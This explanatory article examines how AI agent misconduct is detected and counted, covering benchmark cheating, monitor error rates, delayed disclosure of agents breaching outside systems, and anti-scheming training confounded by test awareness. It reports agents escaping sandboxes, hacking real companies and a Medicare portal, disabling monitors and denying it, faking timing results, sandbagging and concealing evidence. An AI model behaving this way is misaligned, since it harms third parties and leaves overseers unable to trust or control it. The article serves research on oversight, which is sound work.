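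METR does not say in its post how it detected Sol's cheating. In earlier evaluations, METR (2025) found cheating by using AI monitors, looking into unusual scores, and searching transcripts for words such as "exploit" and "hack". METR (2026) reported in February that it had since improved its monitors.

METR was somewhat reassured by how overt Sol's misconduct was. OpenAI had monitored its own use of the model and shared incidents with METR, including some in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that a company able to find and report these would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. The incidents are some evidence about OpenAI's monitoring, but they can't be used to determine how many others OpenAI missed, and OpenAI would catch fewer incidents if a model concealed its misconduct well.

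METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. A lower count of detected violations could therefore mean either that models misbehave less or that they hide it better. METR thinks an ordinary test before release cannot determine which, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's independence was also limited because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

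### What outcome scores leave out

Most agent benchmarks check only the final result, so an agent can break a rule on the way and still get full marks. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this happens when agents work in a web browser. It has 375 tasks in three business applications, including a customer database and the back office of an online shop, with rules such as asking the user before deleting a record. Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed.

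That 38% excludes violations in tasks the agents failed to complete, which Levy and colleagues count separately. The share of tasks completed within the rules fell from 18.2% with one rule to 7.1% with five or more. More rules give an agent more chances to break one, but tasks with many rules may also be harder, so rule-breaking may not explain the whole drop. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models may have quite different rates.

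Levy and colleagues could detect these violations automatically because they had written a check for each rule. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should also read the full logs, since nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They demonstrate this on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but an AI judge that reviewed the conversations found that persistent customers had talked GPT-4 Turbo into a credit, refund or upgrade against the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

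Logs can also show that a failure was not the agent's fault. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. In some, the answer key required the agent to break the written policy. The benchmark's score is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of five attempts. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score across 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. On average, the models had passed about 10.4 of the 50 tasks, and about 10 of those were among the 25 sound ones. They had therefore passed almost none of the flawed tasks, and their recorded failures on that half of the benchmark were mostly due to defects in the tasks.

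Sometimes the developer has done the cheating. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues used an AI auditor to read 364 transcripts from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ranking of agents that work in a computer's command line. The software around the model had given it instruction files that, for two tasks, clearly contained the exact answers. When Stein and colleagues replaced the result of every run that referred to such a file with that of the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and the entry dropped from first place to fourteenth. This may overcorrect, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks without help. Still, readers could not have detected the problem from the published pass rate alone.

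### Attempted and completed violations

When a safeguard blocks an agent's forbidden actions, anyone who looks only at results will miss the attempts. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested this in a simulated bank that forbade transferring more than $1,000 or splitting larger sums to get around the limit. One version of the bank blocked forbidden transfers and recorded them as attempts, while the other let them through. On prompts that required some arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the blocking version and completed one in 41% in the permissive version.

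Yu, Carroll and Bentley conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe attempts. Their figures do not support this, because the 41% comes from the version in which the software blocked nothing. If the agent had behaved the same way in both versions, its attempts should mostly have succeeded in the permissive one. They say the agent received the same information in both versions and that they turned off random variation in its output. Yet in their worked example, the agent tried one transfer of $2,000 in the blocking version and made two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive one, so something other than the blocking seems to have differed. They also give the sample size as 50 in one place and 100 in another. The two models they tested, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, are small and old by 2026 standards.

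In the blocking version, the number of completed violations was bound to be zero, however often the agent tried. An operator who trusts the block may care only about completed transfers, but an evaluator who wants to know how the model would behave without the block needs to count attempts. Testing the model without tools would not have revealed these attempts either. When Llama 3.1 could only give written answers to the same prompts, it never broke the policy, but with tools its violation rate reached 85% on one type of prompt.

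### How accurate are automated readers?

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had too many benchmarks and models to review every transcript by hand, so it used language models to search for cheating. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that this only shifts the problem to the judge, which is also an AI that makes mistakes. They answer that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but whether it is easy enough depends on the judge's error rates.

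METR measured the sensitivity and specificity of its monitors in October 2025, using the 2,690 transcripts in its MALT collection that people had reviewed by hand. Each monitor scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for how suspicious it was. METR then set the threshold so that 5% of harmless runs would be flagged, about as many false alarms as its staff could reread during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best monitor had a specificity of 95% and caught 87% of the runs in which an agent had tried to cheat (its sensitivity).

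Suppose METR used this monitor on 2,000 runs, 100 of which involved cheating. It would flag 87 of those and 95 of the 1,900 honest runs, which is 182 runs, or 9.1% of the total. The Rogan–Gladen correction corrects this to 0.041 / 0.82, or 5%. If staff reread all 182 flagged runs and clear the honest ones, 87 remain, and dividing by 0.87 gives 100.

Kirgis and colleagues provide a less favourable example. They had GPT-5 look for flawed tasks in τ-Bench Airline and compared its verdicts with their own manual ones. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 flawed tasks (92% sensitivity) but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones (52% specificity). The same arithmetic applies to benchmark flaws as to agent violations, so the correction divides by 0.44.

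The divisor also determines how precise the corrected rate is. If an evaluation of *n* runs has a recorded rate of *r*, the 95% margin of error on the corrected rate is about

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies this to 400 runs with a true rate of 20%, on the generous assumption that the evaluators know the detector's error rates exactly.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Divisor | Expected recorded rate | Margin on corrected rate |
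|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 20.0% | ±3.9 points |
| METR's best monitor | 87% | 95% | 0.82 | 21.4% | ±4.9 points |
| GPT-5 on flawed tasks | 92% | 52% | 0.44 | 56.8% | ±11.0 points |
| Invented weak detector | 55% | 55% | 0.10 | 47.0% | ±48.9 points |

With the weak detector, the estimate of 20% is compatible with a true value anywhere from zero to nearly 70%. The evaluators would need about 150 times as many runs to match the margin of error of a perfect detector.

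The error rates are also uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues estimated GPT-5's specificity from only 25 tasks, so its standard error is about 10 percentage points. A recorded rate of 56.8% would correct to about 35% if specificity were 62%, but to an impossible −4% if it were 42%. A judge like this could still help a person decide which transcripts to read first, but its corrected rates would be close to useless without a much larger set of human labels.

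Human labels are not perfect either. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand and disagreed with Kirgis and colleagues on nine. But the choice of labels makes little difference to GPT-5's result. GPT-5 caught 22 of the 24 tasks that Amazon labeled flawed and cleared 13 of the 26 that Amazon labeled sound.

A more serious weakness of METR's 87% figure is that it covers only the kinds of cheating METR already knew how to find. METR found its 103 natural examples through odd scores, keyword searches and AI classification. Cheating that escaped all three methods never entered the collection, so missing it could not lower the monitors' score. Audits with planted faults avoid this problem because the auditors' results can be compared with a known list. METR also warns that agents may learn to hide their cheating better than the agents in MALT did.

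Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program altered the clock so that the scoring software would register only a thousandth of the elapsed time, and described the change in a code comment. A monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

A better transcript reader can greatly change the recorded rate even if the agents behave the same way. Stein and colleagues ran their auditor on transcripts from CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, and found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), about four times the rate earlier audits had estimated. If those audits covered comparable runs, they missed at least three quarters of the cheating. The reader's instructions also matter. NIST, the agency to which CAISI belongs, reports that AI reviewers did best when given concrete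 examples of what to flag and what to leave alone, with a separate list for each benchmark. Error rates measured with one set of instructions may therefore not hold for another.

### Does reading the reasoning overcount violations?

A judge that reads an agent's reasoning may flag a run in which the agent considered cheating but didn't. Kirgis and colleagues mention two cases involving OpenAI's o3. In one, the model considered underperforming on a test of its abilities but then answered honestly. A violation is an act, so a judge that counts this case as one has raised a false alarm. In the other, the model searched a task's metadata for a leaked solution and didn't find one. That search breaks a rule if the task forbids looking for the solution.

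The objection is therefore right about judges that treat thoughts and acts alike. In a capability test, such a judge would also count honest successes as failures, making the model look weaker than it is. But evaluators can instruct a judge to ignore thoughts. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, instructed their judge to count an agent as giving in to a persistent customer only if it had taken the forbidden action or committed itself to taking it.

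A judge may not need to see an agent's reasoning to detect cheating. METR hid the reasoning from its monitors and found that this made little difference to how well they detected cheating, probably because an attempt to cheat shows up in the code the agent writes. METR had only a few suitable runs for this comparison. A judge that relied on stated intentions would also miss cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by the researcher Kunvar Thaman that agents gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes in which they exploited a test, so such a judge would have missed the other 28%. The figure does not show how often agents state such a rationale and then do nothing, which is needed to estimate the overcount.

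Reasoning matters more for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. METR's monitors were clearly worse at detecting it without access to the reasoning, and even with access the best one caught only 78% of cases at the same false-alarm rate. An agent that gives a wrong answer on purpose may produce exactly the same output as one that made a mistake, so a judge that ignores what the agent wrote about its intentions may be unable to tell them apart.

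## Security breaches that AI developers found months later

METR at least looked for cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs before publishing a score. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all learned that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Some of these breaches had gone unnoticed for months. Most happened during cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask a model to break into a simulated target.

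| Incident (all 2026) | When it happened | Who noticed it | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters a third party's system | January | Anthropic | August | 9 September |
| Three Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | April or later | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies | May | Irregular, the firm running the test | Late July | 18 September |
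| OpenAI agents use other people's leaked Hugging Face credentials | 13 and 26 May | OpenAI | Between 26 May and 26 August | 26 August |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says only that the earliest of the three breaches in the second row dates to April. The January case comes from a longer assessment by Anthropic, which was released on 9 September, according to Financial News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Case of 'AI Hacking External Systems'* (2026). Both rows about Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, are based on OpenAI's technical report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*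 reconstructs the Australian timeline from documents tabled in parliament.

The dates for Google come from press reports. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google thought the breaches did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm. Google confirmed them after a *Wall Street Journal* report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

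The list is incomplete. Engadget also mentions a case at Meta and a May intrusion by OpenAI agents into RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in early September OpenAI confirmed an incident involving a German wiki. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

### How many breaches were public by 30 June?

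At least seven of the breaches in the table had happened by 30 June: Anthropic's January case, one or more of its next three, Google's three, OpenAI's use of leaked credentials in May, and the Medicare breach. None was public by then. One or more of Anthropic's became public in July, OpenAI's May case in August, and the other five in September.

All seven breaches were public by the end of September, but the list was compiled from public reports, so this doesn't show how many breaches remain undiscovered. It is more informative that none of the seven was public on 30 June, so a list compiled that day would have been empty.

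*Reporting delay* is the time between an event and its appearance in a count. Suppose *N* incidents happen in some month, and *F*(*d*) is the share that become public within *d* days. After *d* days, the expected public count is *N* × *F*(*d*). *F* can only rise with time, so a recent count is a lower bound on *N*, provided the reports are true. Dividing the count by *F*(*d*) would give an estimate of *N*, but *F* has to come from older incidents, and some of those may still be unnoticed in logs. The known delays are therefore biased towards short ones.

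Even the known delays are long. The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find and document it, and another 29 to email the Australian government. The prime minister announced it 13 days later. Only the first period involved detection. OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a full account and should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Some of the delay is also deliberate policy. The reporting framework that OpenAI published on 16 September puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

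Anthropic's January case took at least 221 days to become public. With the same delay, a breach in September 2026 would become public between April and June 2027. Every incident in the table dates from July or earlier, and better controls since the Hugging Face attack may be part of the reason. But even if nothing had improved, the delay would make the most recent months appear to have fewer incidents than they did.

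Dating incidents by when they were reported adds another distortion. The OECD's public registry entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but its summary places the breaches between April and July. A chart based on such dates would show a surge of incidents in late summer, when developers were mostly finding old ones.

### What prompted the searches

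Most of the later discoveries followed from the attack on Hugging Face. The company disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were involved. Two days later Anthropic, citing that announcement, began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It identified three breaches the next day. Irregular told Google about the Gemini breaches in late July, after the news about OpenAI, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

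Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts that included the January breach. The company came across the batch in August while gathering material for METR, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

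The first search found three of the four incidents now known, so its sensitivity was at most 75%. The wider search found all four, but four cases are too few to show that it misses nothing. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Anthropic also knew about these four before it began the wider search, and they may well be easier to find than a breach nobody has described yet.

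The number of runs searched is also a poor denominator for a rate of misconduct. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, or one in about 23,500 of those reviewed. All four incidents involved seven runs, or one in about 69 million of the larger set. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because Anthropic added many transcripts from other kinds of work, most of which presumably gave the model no opportunity for similar misconduct. A useful rate would divide by the number of runs in which the model faced a similar task with an open connection.

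### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several chances to recognise the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. In May, agents that could not get files they needed began leaving notes for one another on an internal server for software packages. By 26 May, some of them had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

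On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They blocked the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

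Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and June.

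An alert leads to a recorded incident only if somebody understands the alert. On 27 June the tool flagged the right activity, but the run continued. If a monitor flags 90% of violations and staff recognise only half of those as violations, the whole process detects 45% of violations, although a test of the monitor alone would show 90%.

### Failures that pre-release tests had not captured

On 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Some staff had been using the model internally and saw it misbehave in ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured.

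In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat app. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for results to be posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its *sandbox*, the sealed environment it ran in, and then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead of looking for a way out. A test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded no violation by either kind of model.

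OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported that it had since observed no serious circumvention. That report covered a closely monitored model. The Medicare breach had already happened in a different setting, and OpenAI's security team documented it up to three weeks after the report.

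Anthropic also had no warning of its breaches from its pre-release audits. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the exercise's scope. When it later built such a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models correctly said, before acting, that the environment was simulated.

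Counting violations in the original exercises would not have revealed the breaches, even with a perfect detector. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but none of its prompts said which systems were off limits. The most harmful thing these agents did, breaking into a real company's database, therefore violated no rule stated in the exercise.

### When detection depends on the agent

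In October OpenAI disclosed that two coding agents had weakened its monitoring for misbehaviour while doing ordinary engineering work. In one case the monitor kept recording but no longer alerted anyone. In the other the agent removed the monitor from the software it was working on and denied doing so when the user asked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents tend to evade monitoring in particular or fail to understand why it matters.

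An agent that switches off its monitor undermines the usual correction for missed violations. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 runs contain a violation, and that the agent switches the monitor off in ten of them. The monitor catches 27 of the other 30, or 90%, and raises no false alarms. Evaluators who measured its sensitivity on runs where it was working would divide 27 by 0.9 and report 30 violations. Their estimate would omit the other ten, which may be the ones they most want to know about, and the calibration data would not reveal the omission.

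An agent can also mislead a monitor without tampering with it. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught its breaches. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a set of monitors that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, in which the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The model had argued in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this.

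Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake. On 30 July they wrote that the models had attacked real targets that they believed were part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, they had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on. They conceded that they should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. A later review can therefore change how incidents are classified as well as how many are counted.

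### What incident registries count

A registry collects incidents that have become public, so every delay and gap described above also affects it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, with a cut-off of 5 September 2026. Anthropic's January case became public four days after the cut-off, and Google's breaches and the Medicare breach became public later that month.

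Kumar and colleagues warn that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy". The counts depend largely on who publishes. Their main group contains 336 records of generative AI systems that took the action themselves, and 24% of these involved actual harm. One research site was the leading source for 75 of the records, none of which involved actual harm. Without the ten largest sources, the share with actual harm rises to 40%. NASA similarly warns that reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

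Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records, but they say these duplicates cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method requires the two catches to be independent, and incident databases and news reports draw on one another. Kumar and colleagues' employer sells agent-security products and could benefit from alarming numbers, which makes their caution more credible.

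Using such counts to compare developers is even riskier. On 10 September, the public record included four breaches like those in the table for Anthropic and none for Google, although Google had known about its three since late July. Anthropic's total was higher partly because it had searched its logs and published what it found, so a ranking by disclosed incidents would penalise it for searching and publishing.

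### Did detection work in the end?

Detection partly worked in these cases, since the developers eventually found the breaches and disclosed them. The companies had kept their transcripts, so they could search them again with better questions, and Anthropic did so and published a fourth case that made it look worse. A count of violations is much more useful when developers update it after each search and give the date and the number of runs searched.

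But the evidence for this reply consists of breaches that the searches found, so it cannot include a breach that every search missed. The discoveries also came too late for some of the decisions that tests are supposed to inform. Anthropic runs these exercises before it releases a model, but it found the January breach months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI staff looked into the alert of 27 June and let the test continue, and two weeks later the company's agents entered Hugging Face.

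It also took an unusually visible attack to start the searches. OpenAI might have caught its own agents without Hugging Face's announcement, since a separate internal alert on 19 July led its staff to the stolen credentials. But Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and without it the three breaches might have stayed in the logs for much longer. Asking the victims, as crime surveys do, would still have missed breaches. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government is now investigating why its systems failed to detect the Medicare breach.

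## Anti-scheming training and tests that models recognise

Anthropic's two newer models misbehaved less often than Claude Mythos 5 in a test that they recognised as simulated, so their lower rate is hard to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, ran into the same problem in September 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to *scheme*, which means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The recorded rate of scheming-like behaviour fell about thirtyfold, but both models became more likely to mention in their reasoning that they were in a test.

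### What the study counted

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses *covert actions* as a proxy for scheming and defines them as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The proxy is inexact, because a model that lies about having finished a job takes a covert action even if it has no hidden agenda beyond looking competent. Identifying a covert action also requires judging whether the model acted deliberately, and OpenAI says the results depend on being able to read and trust the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

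The researchers never told the models to be covert, but built situations in which covert behaviour would give them an advantage. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a follow-up from the same two organisations, describes several of these situations. In Log Falsification, the model records values that exceed a required threshold, honest logs would bring penalties, and its instructions strongly emphasise a goal. In Impossible Coding Task, the model has to fix a software problem that has no solution, and the researchers check whether it falsely claims to have fixed it. In one version of Sandbagging QA, the model has no assigned goal but learns that if it answers questions too well, its developers will remove some of its capabilities and not deploy it.

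The full test set had 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers built it separately from the training environments, with different methods and for different uses, so that a model could not pass just by remembering its training.

The researchers trained the models with *deliberative alignment*. They wrote a short list of principles and taught the models to read it and reason about it before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report any breach, and to refuse and escalate if it cannot comply. OpenAI worried that a model punished for each lie might learn only to avoid getting caught, and hoped that reasoning from principles would carry over better to new situations. The training environments covered only the temptation to break rules in secret.

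| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The figures for test awareness come from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The improvement in conduct also held up fairly well when the researchers trained o4-mini further in skills such as coding, which raised its covert action rate from 0.3% to only 0.8%. In the rare remaining failures, the models ignored the principles, reasoned about them and acted covertly anyway, or in a few cases invented new principles.

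### Better conduct or better recognition?

A fall in covert actions could mean that the models behave better, or that they have become better at recognising tests and behave well only during tests. Either change would lower the recorded rate. In the chain from harm to record, the first would do so by lowering the rate of harmful conduct in use, and the second by lowering the test-to-use ratio.

The published figures limit how much of the fall in covert actions can be explained by the test awareness that models mention. Suppose every run in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action. Its rate would then have been at most 0.4% + 4.5%, or 4.9%, still far below the 13% before training. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, against 8.7% before training. Most of o3's fall and at least a third of o4-mini's therefore need another explanation, which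 may be better conduct or recognition that the models did not put into words.

OpenAI also tested the effect of the training on conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, including cases in which ChatGPT had claimed to have done work it had not done. Deception in these conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a factor of 2.2, compared with a factor of 30 on the scheming tests. The gap could be explained by the models recognising the scheming tests and behaving well partly for that reason. But OpenAI measured deception differently in the two settings and warns against comparing the results directly. Training against secret rule-breaking may also do little to change a habit such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code. OpenAI says it does not fully understand the difference.

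In another experiment, the researchers gave a copy of o4-mini a known hidden goal by training it to sabotage its successor. This also made the model more covert in unrelated tasks. After anti-scheming training, it followed the principles consistently in the standard tests, but Apollo Research found cases through additional red-teaming in which it still broke them to pursue the hidden goal. The standard tests therefore overstated how much the model had improved. Apollo adds that this was an easy case in one respect, since nobody had tried to make the model resist the training.

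### Editing the model's reasoning

To find out whether recognising a test changes what a model does, the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from o3's chain of thought, and covert actions became more common. Covert actions became rarer when they added such reasoning.

This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning and kept the scenario the same. In a correlation, runs in which a model mentions a test may also differ from other runs in other ways, such as having a cruder scenario or a weaker temptation. The experiment shows that recognising a test can lower the count, but not how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% was due to recognition.

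An inserted remark about a test of honesty may also improve the model's behaviour just by mentioning honesty, rather than by telling the model that it is in a test. The method also applies only to recognition in the written reasoning, because researchers cannot delete a thought that the model never wrote down.

Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test, either. Apollo found that the models sometimes guessed a test's purpose correctly and misbehaved anyway, and that they often guessed wrongly.

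### Suppressing the recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried to suppress a model's recognition of tests even when the model does not write it down. As a language model processes text, it computes many numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to concepts. Researchers can find such a pattern and subtract it while the model runs. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes doing this with patterns related to being tested. Some were *features*, patterns that a separate tool had extracted from the model, such as one for "fake or suspicious content". Others came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as testing and ordinary conversation.

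According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that the "fake or suspicious content" feature grew stronger during training. Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to evaluation awareness (Fortune, 2025).

The effect of suppression depended on the test. In 50 scenarios where it could sabotage research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested every time and never misbehaved. With the patterns suppressed, it mentioned the test less often and misbehaved in a few percent of runs. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in over 40%. In a test involving financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% of runs and never misbehaved, with or without suppression.

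These samples are small. If suppression made no difference in the sabotage test and three of the 100 runs would have gone wrong anyway, all three would fall among the 50 suppressed runs about one time in eight. By the rule of three, zero failures in 50 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. But the gap to Sonnet 4's 40% is much too large to be chance.

The effects were larger in audits, in which another AI model set up 50 scenarios and looked for misconduct. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter under competitive pressure, and some of the available data was real user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left that data out. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that it was explicitly violating the policy. Most of the added misconduct likewise came from the model going along with a bad instruction or a leading situation.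 It did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

Anthropic ran the same experiments on a copy of the model saved earlier in training. Suppressing almost any of the patterns stopped this copy from mentioning tests at all, and its misconduct rose much more than the final model's, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic takes this to mean that part of the improvement during training came from recognising tests and part did not. Alternatively, the final model's recognition of tests may have been harder to suppress.

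### Does suppression simply damage the model?

Subtracting patterns from a model's internal activity is a crude intervention, and an impaired model may behave badly without having any disposition to do so. One of Anthropic's examples may be such a case. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to cover up evidence in a simulated company, but with the patterns suppressed it did its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files, without the reasoning aloud that usually accompanies such misconduct. Anthropic concedes that the intervention may have degraded the model's reasoning or pushed it into taking whatever actions were available.

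As a control, the researchers suppressed randomly chosen features at the same strength. In the audits, the strongest effects of suppressing test-related patterns were significantly larger than any effect of suppressing random features. General disturbance to the model therefore cannot explain those effects, although it may explain some of the weaker ones.

The results with random features do not rule out a narrower objection, that a pattern might combine recognition of tests with something else that matters for good behaviour, so that suppressing it would remove both. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because its pairs of prompts did not mention good or bad conduct and the features did not seem to encode ethics, but it cannot rule this out. The objection seems especially relevant to the feature for "fake or suspicious content", because an assistant also needs to recognise suspicious documents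 in real use, such as forged invoices, and might do harm if it could not.

Anthropic also examined the model's behaviour without intervening on it, which avoids both objections. It took 1,000 responses from the earlier copy of the model, ten for each of 100 tempting scenarios, and checked how active the features had been. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. This suggests that recognising tests plays some role in the model's behaviour without intervention, but Anthropic stresses that the prediction was weak and left most of the variation unexplained.

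The comparison with older models is the strongest result. Even in the most effective suppression experiments, the final Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4, and in the audits its behaviour never became more concerning than that of Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The comparison also put Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage, because the older models kept whatever ability they had to recognise tests. This is evidence that Sonnet 4.5 behaved better in these scenarios, which the count of zero alone could not have shown.

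Sonnet 4.5 may not have been deceiving anyone on purpose. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The motive makes little difference for forecasting behaviour in use, because a model that is reminded of its principles only in tests will behave worse outside them.

### Later Claude models

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed so much awareness of being tested that Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests, which tempted the model to commit blackmail or murder, or to frame someone for financial crimes. In a system card passage quoted by the blogger Willison, Anthropic writes that it expected "high unverbalized awareness across the board" and did not trust the results to reflect how the model would behave in real situations of that kind. All the prompts were variants of three basic stories, so a model that recognised one as a test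 would probably recognise the rest.

Anthropic repeated the suppression test on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, savvyoverthinking's critical commentary on the model's system card, reports that misconduct rose again, most of all in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful standing instructions. The added misconduct in Sonnet 4.5 was also mostly compliance.

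METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and agreed with much of it. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since evaluation awareness might have weakened their results. METR also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour the tests had missed and suspected more remained undetected. It recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

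Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. The model's internal representations also seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. But Anthropic says this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

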